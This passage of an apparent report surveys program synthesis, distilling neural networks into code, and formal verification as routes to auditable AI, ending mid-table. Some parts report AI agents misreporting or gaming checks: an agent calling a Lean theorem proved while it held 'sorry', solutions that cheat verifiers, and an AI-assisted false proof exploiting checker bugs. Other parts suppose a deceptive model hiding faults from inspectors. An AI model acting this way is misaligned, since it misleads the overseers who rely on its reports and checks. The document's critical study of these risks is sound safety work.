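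FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Reading its code led to a more interesting result. One function, which built a related object with 12 coordinates, repeatedly compared each coordinate with those four and eight places before it. The researchers realized that it treated the coordinates as four groups of three, and confirmed that rotating the coordinates within any group left the object unchanged. They then searched only for objects with this symmetry. There are far fewer of these, so they could look at much larger cases.

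Mathematicians use such objects to prove lower bounds on how fast cap sets grow with dimension. FunSearch's first program raised the previous bound of 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the search for symmetric objects then raised it to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years. About four fifths of the gain came after people had read the code.

Several features of the system favoured readable programs. Only a short function could change, and the search preferred shorter versions of it. The language model had also learned from code that people wrote, which biased it towards similar code in a way that traditional genetic programming is not. Even so, the function behind the 512-point set was untidy, and the researchers had to simplify it by hand. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also call the programs interpretable by comparison with raw lists of numbers, which is an easy standard to meet because one such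 list would contain more than 200,000 vectors.

FunSearch's functions were at most 10–20 lines long, while its successor AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mostly in a "search mode". In this mode, each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far. The final result often comes from a chain of specialized programs. The researchers found these programs hard to interpret, but they could still study the objects, one of which inspired a paper by Terence Tao, a co-author of the 2025 work.

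They also used a "generalizer mode", in which one program has to solve a problem for every size *n*. This is harder, but it rewards programs that capture a pattern, and one of those programs inspired another paper by Tao. So whether people learn anything from the code depends a lot on the task they set.

Mathematicians who use a program to find an object can keep the object and discard the program, however ugly it is. Users of a program-built AI can rarely do this, because they need the program itself. A steel mill, for example, has to run its controller, so inspectors have to understand the controller's code.

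Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. In the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. This growth is mild compared with classic bloat, and programs for coding contests, which started out large, hardly grew. But the constants are a problem for readers, for the same reason as the −1.84 in the scheduling policy, and tuning them was the most common kind of edit.

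Much of the detail in these programs also seems arbitrary. About 30% of the lines a run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. When Pelleriti and colleagues reran the prompts that had led to breakthroughs, the new programs typically recovered 76% of the original score but were almost never the same as the originals. A particular line may therefore be there for no good reason. *EvoMaestro* (2026) adds that many likely users are scientists who can judge an idea in their own field but may need help connecting it to the generated code.

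### Names and comments that a model writes

A program-built AI would also have a library of shared routines, and the compression algorithms that extract them usually give them names like `fn_42`. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write better names. The system shows the model each routine with examples of its use and prompts it for a name and a short description. It names the routines one at a time, so later names can build on earlier ones. For example, the model gave the name `vowel_regex` to a routine that matches *a*, *e*, *i*, *o* or *u*, so a reader can easily see that `not vowel_regex` means a consonant.

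These names help machines too. When Grand and colleagues tested a language model on text-editing tasks, it solved an average of 76.1% of the problems with no library and 53.2% with a library of unnamed routines. Adding names and descriptions to the library raised this to 62.9%. On drawing tasks the names made no difference, which they attribute to errors in the names.

Some of these errors would mislead a human reader as well. The model named two polygon-drawing routines after how they work, moving and rotating in a loop, rather than what they are for. It correctly wrote that one routine changes an angle at each step, then used similar wording for other routines where it was ambiguous or false. It described one length as doubling when it stays constant. Because each description can influence the next, one mistake can spread through a library.

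LILO had no step that tested the descriptions against the code, but a version of LINT could do this. A second model would rebuild each routine from its description alone, and a computer would compare the results. A false claim about doubling lengths would produce the wrong drawing and fail immediately. A name like "move and rotate in a loop" might pass because it contains enough information to rebuild the routine, even though it tells the reader little about the routine's purpose. Until someone runs such tests, treating generated names as hints is safest.

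### Human review of a whole codebase

Companies already have to deal with machine-written code in quantities that no individual can read. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer by using AI. By April 2026 it had succeeded, and AI was writing about 90% of them. Here is how review changed:

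| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. If 61 of every 100 pull requests originally went through without a written human comment, about 245 of every 310 did after the expansion. The number of pull requests that people didn't comment on therefore grew about fourfold, and the amount of code in them probably grew more, because the typical pull request also became longer.

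This didn't cause any obvious disaster. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow AI-written changes. This is evidence against the view that code quickly deteriorates when nobody reads it. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. The measures also don't show whether anyone at the company still understands the code, which is what an inspector would want to know.

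Some staff at AI companies say they have largely stopped reading code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, says that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the model to read what the first one wrote. These are individual remarks, but they fit the paper's finding that human review comments per line of code have declined in leading open-source AI projects.

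None of this code came from an AI built from synthesized programs, and companies could hire more reviewers or slow down. But a system that writes its own library would also produce code faster than people could review it, and there would be even less reason to wait for their review.

### AI as a reader of code

One reply is that people don't have to read the code themselves, because AI can read it and explain it to them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 79% already used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review.

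AI can make sense of code that is far less legible than a synthesized library. For example, hobbyists use it to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the compiled programs. The task suits AI because a computer can check the result against the original game. Anyone relying on the reconstruction has to trust that comparison, but not the AI's account of its own work. However, the comparison would miss misleading variable names and comments, because they don't affect how the game runs.

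One of AlphaEvolve's programs is an even more encouraging case. It generates a construction for the finite field Kakeya problem, which is to find how few points a set can have if it contains a line in every direction. Georgiev and colleagues gave the program to another AI, Deep Think, which proved that the construction works and found a formula for its size. A third AI, AlphaProof, then wrote the proof in a formal language so that a proof checker could confirm it. People can rely on the result without trusting any of the three systems, as long as they trust the proof checker and confirm that the formal statement means what it seems to mean.

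It would be unwise to expect this for a whole library. Mathematicians already wanted to understand the Kakeya problem and could state it precisely. A typical routine in an AI's library would attract no such interest, and there might be no precise statement of what it is supposed to do.

Without an independent check, the inspector has to trust the model that explains the code. The explanation might be wrong by accident, as LILO's was about the doubling length. If the same model wrote the code, its explanation may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the fault. A deceptive model could leave the fault out. In each case the inspector is relying on a neural network again, and program synthesis was supposed to make that unnecessary.

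People can reduce this dependence by asking for explanations they can test. For example, the model could predict what a routine will do on inputs the inspector chooses, and the inspector could then run the routine to check the prediction. The inspector still has to trust that those inputs cover the cases that matter, and few people would think to try a slab 5.400015 mm thick.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest testing the people as well. They propose comprehension audits, in which the staff responsible for a piece of work explain it to independent experts without help from AI. If they can't, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until they can. The audits would sample only some of the work, but Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if staff don't understand a quarter of it, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure. If staff fail to understand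 only one piece of work in a hundred, that chance falls to about 16%.

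## Turning a trained network into code

Trained neural networks can do many tasks for which nobody has found a program by search. Some researchers therefore want to train a network first and then replace what it has learned with an explicit program that does the same job, a process called distillation into code. If this worked in general, people could have a network's abilities in a form they can inspect.

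### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) centres its plan for safe AI on turning trained networks into code. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research. Neural networks first discover useful algorithms and knowledge, and people write a specification with help from AI. An AI then writes ordinary code that does what the network did, along with a formal proof that the code meets the specification. A proof checker verifies the proof, and people deploy only the code, ideally on hardware that runs only code with a checked proof.

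The plan uses a neural network to learn a task and conventional code to carry it out. A network learns well because training can adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces its errors. Programs can't be adjusted this way, because changing a single operation can break them. Once training has finished, this advantage no longer matters, and the network is just one way of carrying out a computation. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expect no loss of performance when conventional software replaces it. This is plausible for an algorithm like sorting, but it assumes that a conventional program of manageable size exists for everything the network does.

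They describe two ways to get the code. The network could write it, much as a physicist writes down a law for falling objects. They concede that an AI may need at least human-level general intelligence to convert all its knowledge this way, which some researchers would consider too late. A second AI could instead study the network's weights and work out what they compute. The two approaches may produce different code, because a network that writes code for a task may describe a different method from the one it uses itself.

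### Testing whether smarter networks are easier to extract

In his 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted. Cats can't write code, and people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into code. He expects systems close to superintelligence to be very good at turning their knowledge into code. If he is right, the most powerful networks would also be the easiest to replace with code.

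He doesn't define the share, but one could define it as the score of code that a model wrote in advance, running alone, divided by the model's score when it answers the same tasks directly. If the code scores 40 and the model scores 80, the extractable share is a half. Researchers could repeat this with increasingly capable models, and the conjecture would fail if the share stayed flat or fell. The code must not call another network. The tasks should be new, because a model that has read thousands of sorting routines can write one without extracting anything from its own way of sorting. They should also include skills such as recognising faces, since a test of algorithms alone would favour the conjecture.

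To test the approach that studies weights, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a benchmark of networks trained on data from known algorithms, such as Quicksort. Researchers would try to recover an equivalent algorithm given only the network and perhaps its training data. Repeating the test with harder algorithms and larger networks would show whether the share of algorithms recovered rises or falls.

Even if the conjecture is true, the number of skills people can't extract could grow as models get stronger. If a weak model has 100 skills and people can extract 20% of them, 80 remain in the weights. If a strong model has 10,000 skills and people can extract 60%, 4,000 remain.

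### MIPS and binary addition

So far, the evidence comes from small networks. Tegmark (2023), in an earlier talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, presented a network that had learned to add binary numbers and a program extracted from it automatically. *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024) gives the full method, called MIPS. For addition, it works like this:

1. **Train a recurrent network.** A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a short list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Here each item is a pair of binary digits, one from each number, starting from the right. The network computes *h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *f*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>) and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> = *g*(*h*<sub>*i*</sub>), where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the pair of digits, *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the hidden state and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the next digit of the sum. MIPS looks for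 the smallest network that makes no errors in testing. For addition, a hidden state of two numbers is enough.
2. **Simplify it.** Many sets of weights produce identical behaviour. For example, one can stretch or rotate the hidden state and adjust the other weights to compensate. MIPS uses this freedom to make the weights simpler, then rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. **Map the hidden states to bits or integers.** About 10,000 recorded hidden states fall into four tight clusters, which can represent two bits. These turn out to be the output digit and the carry. There are 24 ways to assign 00, 01, 10 and 11 to the clusters, and MIPS keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. On other tasks the states form a grid of integers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2.
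4. **Read off a finite-state machine.** This is a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input. With four states and four possible pairs of digits, it has 16 rows.
5. **Fit formulas.** MIPS looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table.
6. **Write Python.** It puts the formulas into a standard loop.

The resulting program is equivalent to this:

```
carry = 0
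for each pair of digits a, b, from right to left:
    total = a + b + carry
    write 1 if total is odd, else 0
    carry = 1 if total >= 2, else 0
```

To add 3 and 1, it reads 011 and 001 and writes 0, then 0, then 1 from right to left, which makes 100, or 4. This is the method children learn at school, but the network was trained only on sums and their answers.

The researchers then translated the program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and proved that it adds 10-digit binary numbers correctly. A computer could also have tested all of the roughly one million pairs of such numbers, so the proof is more useful as a demonstration that an ordinary verifier can check extracted code.

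MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks in the 2024 tests, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, and there were 19 that neither solved. GPT-4 Turbo is now far behind the state of the art, so MIPS's success rate is more informative than the comparison. That rate is slightly inflated, because the researchers had removed every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. Extraction failed on about half of the remaining tasks, even though the networks had learned them perfectly.

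In some failures, noise put a few wrong numbers in the table, so no simple formula fitted it, though a person could still guess the rule by looking at the table. In others, the network stored information as a continuous quantity, which has no finite table of states. The labelling step also needs much more computation as the number of clusters grows, because eight clusters have 40,320 possible labellings and sixteen have about 21 trillion.

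### Decompiling a transformer

Language models are usually transformers, which look back over all the earlier text at each step instead of carrying a small hidden state. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from small transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations match those of a transformer. In the paper's version, `select` sets how much weight each position gives to every earlier one, and `aggregate` averages information using those weights. Another operation transforms the information at each position separately, and `project` turns the result into scores for the possible next tokens.

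The method first translates the whole network into RASP. The translation is exact if a simple linear step can replace the normalisation that a transformer applies between its layers. But while a network with one layer of four attention heads becomes 56 lines of code, one with four such layers becomes 16,201,616 lines. Turning a network into explicit code therefore does not necessarily make it easier to understand.

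The next stage prunes the program with causal tests, removing connections and checking whether the predictions change. A training procedure tests many connections together. The method then tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with simple named operations, such as one that matches identical tokens. Huang and colleagues count the extraction as a success if the final program matches the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs.

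Both networks above shrank to equivalent three-line programs for finding the most frequent letter in a string. The programs compute how often each letter occurs, use these frequencies as scores and choose the letter with the highest score. For "banana", the scores are 3/6 for *a*, 2/6 for *n* and 1/6 for *b*.

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs shorter than 50 tokens, then tested them on inputs of up to 150. Extraction worked only for networks that could handle the longer inputs:

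| Type of task | Handled longer inputs | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 extracted | 0 of 3 extracted |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 9 of 14 extracted | 0 of 3 extracted |

The networks that had learned a general rule usually contained a short program, and the others seem to have relied on something more complicated. A failed extraction might therefore be a sign that a network shouldn't be trusted on unfamiliar inputs. It would be an unreliable sign, because the method also failed to extract programs from five networks that handled longer inputs well. For brackets nested up to a fixed depth, the method worked at depths 2, 4 and 12 but failed at depth 3, where the normalisation step could not be simplified.

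The successful programs can also still contain learned functions. The one for sorting has a function that no named operation could replace. Huang and colleagues inspected its outputs on twelve sample inputs and concluded that it picks out the largest entry. This is a sensible reading, but twelve samples aren't enough to establish what the function does on every input.

They doubt that an entire language model could become a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied. It might still contain simple programs for particular jobs. For example, real language models have "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The program extracted from a small string-copying network works the same way.

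### Copying behaviour and proving things about the copy

Researchers can also train a program to imitate a network without examining the network's internals. Two methods from 2018 established this approach for policies. PIRL, by Abhinav Verma, Swarat Chaudhuri and colleagues, trains a network and then searches for a readable program that acts like it. VIPER, by Osbert Bastani and colleagues, produces a decision tree. It also trains the tree on the actions the network would choose in situations the tree reaches, since a small mistake by the tree can lead to situations the network never encountered.

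*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applies the idea to simulated drones that cooperate to capture three targets on a grid. The researchers recorded 100,000 decisions by the drones' networks and trained trees to make the same choices. With the drones' raw observations as inputs, the trees matched the networks' choices 78.2% of the time. After the researchers designed 50 more meaningful inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target, this rose to 97.9%. Each tree had about 1,800 questions, but any one decision passed through at most 15.

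A model checker, which calculates how likely a system is to reach a bad state, put the trees' risk of a collision at 0.3% per run, below the limit of 1%. But this result does not automatically apply to the networks. If a tree and a network disagree in a fraction *ε* of decisions, and a run lasts *H* steps, Farooq and Iqbal show that

*p*<sub>network</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>tree</sub> + *Hε*,

where each *p* is the probability of a collision. With *H* = 200 and *ε* = 0.021, the limit on the network's risk is 0.003 + 4.2, or about 420%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, this guarantees nothing. To keep the limit below 1%, the tree would have to agree with the network in about 99.9965% of decisions.

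The formula gives a pessimistic estimate because it counts every disagreement as a potential crash. In 10,000 simulated runs, drones flown by the networks collided only 0.2% of the time, and just 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to colliding. Farooq and Iqbal make clear that they verified only an abstraction of the networks. Most of the evidence that the networks are safe comes from the simulations, which they could have run without building any trees.

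If people deploy the trees instead, the model checker's results apply to the policies flying the drones. Disagreement with the networks then matters mainly for performance. For example, the trees captured all three targets in 43.8% of runs, against 48.2% for the networks. Tegmark and Omohundro want this arrangement, and it makes the safety case much easier. The model checker's results for the trees still depend on the model of each drone's surroundings, which includes estimates of how the other drones behave.

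A high rate of agreement can be misleading, as a related experiment shows. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small networks directly, without copying an existing network, and used a model checker to examine the new networks. One task was to drive a simulated taxi through two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on fewer than four units of fuel. In one run, a round of edits raised the share of states in which the network chose the best action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the fuel requirement fell from 1 to 0. Presumably the taxi always passed through one of the few states where the network was now wrong. Another edit, guided by the model checker, fixed the problem.

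Checking the network itself avoids the risk that a program copied from it behaves differently, but it was feasible here because the environments were tiny. The largest had 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

### Proving that the copy is exact

A proof about a copy applies to the original if someone also proves that the two always give the same answer. Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, proved this for small networks that answer questions about family trees and graphs. Their method divides all possible inputs into a limited number of cases and calculates a range for the network's output in each. For a network that decides whether someone has a father, the output is between 15.3924 and 15.3925 if there is a father and between −8.4355 and −8.4354 if there isn't. A positive output means yes,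 so the network is equivalent to the formula "there is someone who is this person's father", however many people are in the tree.

They then checked whether each extracted formula matched the rule the network was supposed to learn. They proved a complete match in 74 of 100 attempts on the main tasks and 22 of 40 on auxiliary ones. The proofs also revealed errors that testing had missed. Two networks that counted the arrows leaving a point in a graph had made no mistakes on any test. But their formulas also required at least one point in the graph not to be red, so they failed when every point was red.

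A copy would have to meet this standard before an auditor could rely on it as a description of the original. At present, copies can meet it only under favourable conditions. Hara and Watanabe designed the networks for extraction, with at most 12 hidden nodes, and supplied the correct rules for comparison. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round their results.

### The claim that networks already contain programs

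Whether code can be extracted from a trained network depends partly on what training produces. In his January 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman proposes that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. Training adjusts weights in small steps instead of trying programs one by one, but Furman thinks it may arrive at similar solutions.

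His clearest example is a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It first memorised the training examples and did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, it suddenly got the new ones right too. Researchers found that it had placed the numbers around a circle and was adding them as angles. It gave each possible answer *c* a score that was essentially

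Σ<sub>*k*</sub> cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

summed over a few values of *k*. For the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. For wrong answers, the terms partly cancel out.

Furman also cites Inception v1, in which a detector for dog heads combines simpler detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. He says these cases don't prove the general hypothesis. Most networks look much messier, and he suggests this may be because researchers are examining them at the wrong level. Someone who studied the individual transistors of a games console would also struggle to find the game's program. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any failure to find a program can be blamed on the tools.

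The work on RASP is a better test, and it gives the hypothesis some support. Researchers found short programs in 17 of the 22 networks that handled longer inputs and in none of the six that didn't. But people had designed all the tasks around simple rules, and it is unclear whether the same pattern would appear in a network trained on ordinary text or photographs.

Furman also uses "program" broadly, for any solution built by combining simple pieces that each have only a few inputs, so a program could have millions of lines. Even a short one may be odd to deploy. The modular addition network uses trigonometry, but anyone who wanted to replace it would write `(a + b) % 113`. An auditor who needs to know how the network could fail would want the trigonometric version, though.

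### World knowledge and partial extraction

Addition, sorting and bracket matching have short exact rules, but most of what a language model learns does not. In his 2023 talk, Tegmark predicted that the vast majority of a large model's parameters store facts. He suggested separating those parameters from the much smaller part that contains algorithms, and proving properties of the algorithms only.

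This would help, since people can read and correct a database entry far more easily than a fact spread across many weights. A proof could then show that the code retrieves the right entry, but not that the entry is true. Much knowledge fits neither category. Recognising a cat or an insincere apology depends on weighing many faint cues, and a program that did this might need thousands of constants as unexplained as the −1.84 in the factory scheduling policy. None of the extraction results so far involves such knowledge.

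People may therefore have to settle for extracting part of a network. If they deploy only that part, they lose the network's other abilities, and even small gaps can leave most jobs unfinished. For example, if code can handle 90% of the steps in some line of work and the gaps fall at random, it can finish only about 35% of ten-step jobs. If people keep the network for the missing steps, the proofs cover the whole system only where the code can guarantee safety whatever the network outputs, as in the programs that Chaudhuri describes.

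Partial extraction is riskier when people use the extracted program to audit the original network than when they use it to replace the network. A network might behave well except when a rare phrase appears in its input, perhaps once in a million cases. Pruning would probably remove the part that responds to the phrase, because removing it barely affects the measured agreement. The extracted program would then be safer than the network and could make a good replacement, but an auditor who read it as a description of the network would miss the bad behavior.

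## Proving that a program meets its specification

An auditor who tests a program on a million random inputs has about a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects one input in a million. A formal proof would rule out the fault if the specification forbids it.

### A proof about the largest number in a list

In Dafny, the language used to verify the binary addition program that MIPS extracted, the author writes the specification next to the code, and a verifier tries to prove that the two agree. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a sample file packaged with the language, defines a function that returns the largest number in a list. Here it is in simplified notation, where `x[0]` is the first item:

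```
largest(x):
    requires  x is not empty
    ensures   m is an item of x
    ensures   no item of x is larger than m

    m = x[0]
    k = 0
    while k < length(x):
        invariant  m is an item of x
        invariant  k is at most length(x)
        invariant  none of the first k items is larger than m
        if x[k] > m:
            m = x[k]
        k = k + 1
    return m
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines give the same precondition and postconditions as in the first section. The loop reads the list from left to right and keeps the largest item so far in `m`.

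The loop could run three times or three million times, so the verifier can't follow every possible run. It relies instead on loop invariants, which are statements that must be true each time the program reaches the top of the loop. The proof has three parts:

1. The invariants are true at the start. `m` is the first item, so it is in the list. `k` is 0, so there are no earlier items that could be larger than `m`.
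2. Each pass keeps them true. If `x[k]` is larger than `m`, it replaces `m`, and it must also be at least as large as everything before it. Otherwise `m` stays the same and `x[k]` is no larger. Either way, `m` is now the largest of the first `k` + 1 items, and the program adds 1 to `k`.
3. They imply the postconditions at the end. The loop stops only when `k` is no longer less than the length of the list, and the second invariant prevents it from being greater. The first `k` items are therefore the whole list.

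The verifier also confirms that `x[k]` always exists and that the loop stops, since each pass leaves one fewer item to read.

A similar example from the University of Maryland, a program that finds the smallest number in a list, starts without any annotations. Dafny reports that the list might be empty. A precondition that the list is not empty fixes this, but Dafny still can't prove the postcondition until someone adds a loop invariant, even though the code is already correct.

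The Debian file also contains a proof that any two numbers meeting both postconditions must be equal, so the specification allows only one answer for each list. Specifications for larger programs are rarely this complete.

### Finding a proof and checking it

Somebody had to think of the third invariant. Without it, the other two are still true but aren't enough to prove the result. A stronger version, "no item of `x` is larger than `m`", is false at the start for [4, 9, 2]. A long program may need hundreds of such statements, and no method can reliably find them all.

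Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Suppose a proof has 30 steps, with 20 plausible choices at each. There are about 10<sup>39</sup> possible sequences to search, but a checker only has to confirm the 30 steps in the proof it is given. Because the checker confirms every step, people have to trust it but not the proof's author.

How much software this involves depends on the language. Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust, leave most of the reasoning to large automated solvers. In Lean, the author supplies a full proof, usually with some automation, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes an AI agent that reported an intermediate theorem as proved when it still contained `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, so a reviewer can detect such a gap without reading the proof.

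### Programs that resist proof

Rice's theorem shows that if some programs have a particular behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program eventually stops. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any program always returns the largest number in a list. To find out whether some program *P* stops, one could write this:

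```
Q(x):
    run P
    return the largest number in x
```

`Q` returns the largest number if *P* stops and nothing if *P* runs forever. So if we could always decide whether `Q` is correct, we could always decide whether *P* stops, which is impossible. The same argument works if the last line of `Q` deletes a file and the property is "never deletes a file", as long as *P* only does arithmetic.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent people from proving things about particular programs, as the Dafny example shows. A verifier can also answer "don't know". But even very short programs can defeat everyone who tries:

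```
while n > 1:
    if n is even:  n = n / 2
    else:          n = 3*n + 1
```

Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and stops. The Collatz conjecture is that the process stops from every positive whole number. Mathematicians have worked on the conjecture for nearly a century without finding a proof or a counterexample.

The usual reply is that engineers can restrict how they build programs to make proofs easy, instead of trying to verify arbitrary programs. For example, a loop that gives up after 10,000 steps obviously stops. A language can also forbid open-ended loops, so that every program written in it stops.

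Restricting the programming language to exclude open-ended loops makes some properties easy to prove, but not all. A program that checks whether an even number is the sum of two primes needs no open-ended loop, because it has only finitely many pairs to try. But proving that it answers "yes" for every even number above 2 would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproved since 1742. Designers therefore also have to avoid programs whose correctness depends on hard mathematics.

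### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. The disproof was invalid. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that it exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Lean (2026) warned that a malicious program could use the Lean bug to make the kernel accept any statement as a theorem.

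Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report, and a fix for nanoda already existed. Kumar believes the combination of bugs was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developers had adapted the relevant code from Lean's kernel.

Using several proof checkers that share no code is therefore a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough against a capable AI. A search that rewards any proof the checker accepts will also reward one that exploits a bug in the checker, much as the search for cache rules rewarded rules that under-reported their memory use. A strong AI could examine several checkers and look for a false proof that passes all of them. People would still have to trust much less than if they relied on the AI's own account of its code.

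### The human baseline

The best-known large proof about software shows that the C code of seL4, an operating-system kernel, behaves as its formal specification describes. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) puts the length of the proof at around 165,000 lines, or about 19 for each line of C.

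Ebner puts the effort at about 20 person-years, 11 for the proof itself and the rest for frameworks and tools, while the survey gives a total of 22. At 20 person-years, the team verified roughly 435 lines of C per person per year. At that rate, Chollet's hypothetical 10,000-line general AI would take about 23 person-years, which a large company could easily fund, and a commercial codebase of 6.5 million lines would take about 15,000 person-years.

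The larger estimate may be too low. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* cites a study of seL4 and other large projects suggesting that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. The seL4 team also chose a small kernel that leaves complicated jobs such as memory management to other programs.

### Benchmarks for vericoding

Vericoding means having AI write both a program and the proof that it meets a given specification. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed their quality checks. A language model received a specification and wrote the code and proof. If the verifier rejected them, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually up to five attempts in total. The researchers also checked for tricks such as using `sorry` to skip part of a proof.

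Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALGOVERI* that easy tasks had inflated the earlier scores. Tasks in different languages also varied in difficulty, so the scores weren't directly comparable. The team wrote equivalent specifications in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms and gave the models more attempts.

| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, mostly single functions | 82% | 44% | 27% |
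| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini-3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

The algorithms that are harder to verify depend on facts about a whole data structure. For example, a red-black tree stays balanced so that every search is fast. It is fairly easy to prove that one rearrangement keeps neighbouring items in order, but much harder to prove that inserting an item keeps the whole tree balanced.

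The AlgoVeri scores count only programs that pass the verifier and use the requested algorithm. In Dafny, the verifier accepted 55.8% of Gemini-3 Flash's solutions, but some of those relied on cheating or a simpler method.

Real software consists of many files that depend on each other. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) built 43 such projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. There were ten projects that no agent completed.

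Failures were concentrated in Vero projects that needed long chains of lemmas. If they had been spread evenly, almost no project would have been complete, because an average project has 63 specifications. In the agents' complete solutions, helper lemmas typically made up over 70% of the proof, and agents used most collections of these lemmas for several specifications. DreamCoder's library made sorting easier in a similar way, but the agents' libraries contain proved facts as well as routines. This suggests that an AI good at building libraries might also be good at verification.

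The agents had only 90 minutes per project, and some were still writing proofs when the time ran out. Much stronger models came out later in 2026, so AI can probably do more now than Vero's results show.

### General coding agents and whole systems

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code one lemma at a time and let it choose its own approach. A proof checker tested each attempt and returned any errors, for up to 30 attempts. The agent proved all 4,257 target lemmas in the core of Iris, a system for reasoning about programs that share memory. It also proved all 318 lemmas in a library where earlier AI provers had proved only about one in eight.

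These results are impressive, but experts had already chosen the lemmas and divided the work into manageable pieces. The agent may also have seen some of the published proofs in training. It also proved 72 Iris lemmas that nobody had yet converted to Lean, which is some evidence that it wasn't just repeating memorized proofs, although proofs of those lemmas existed in another language.

Other projects started with software that had no proof. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib into the Lean language and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The theorem covers every compression level and all files smaller than a gigabyte. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote a collection of security programs and proved 49,280 conditions, but the proofs missed one error because nobody had specified the relevant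 property.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used agents to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel. Ebner used agents to write and verify SafeJIT, a small JavaScript engine with a just-in-time compiler, which generates machine code while a program runs. The table compares both projects with seL4.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Time |
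|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | about 8,700 | about 165,000 | about 20 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 | about 1.6 million | 102 days |
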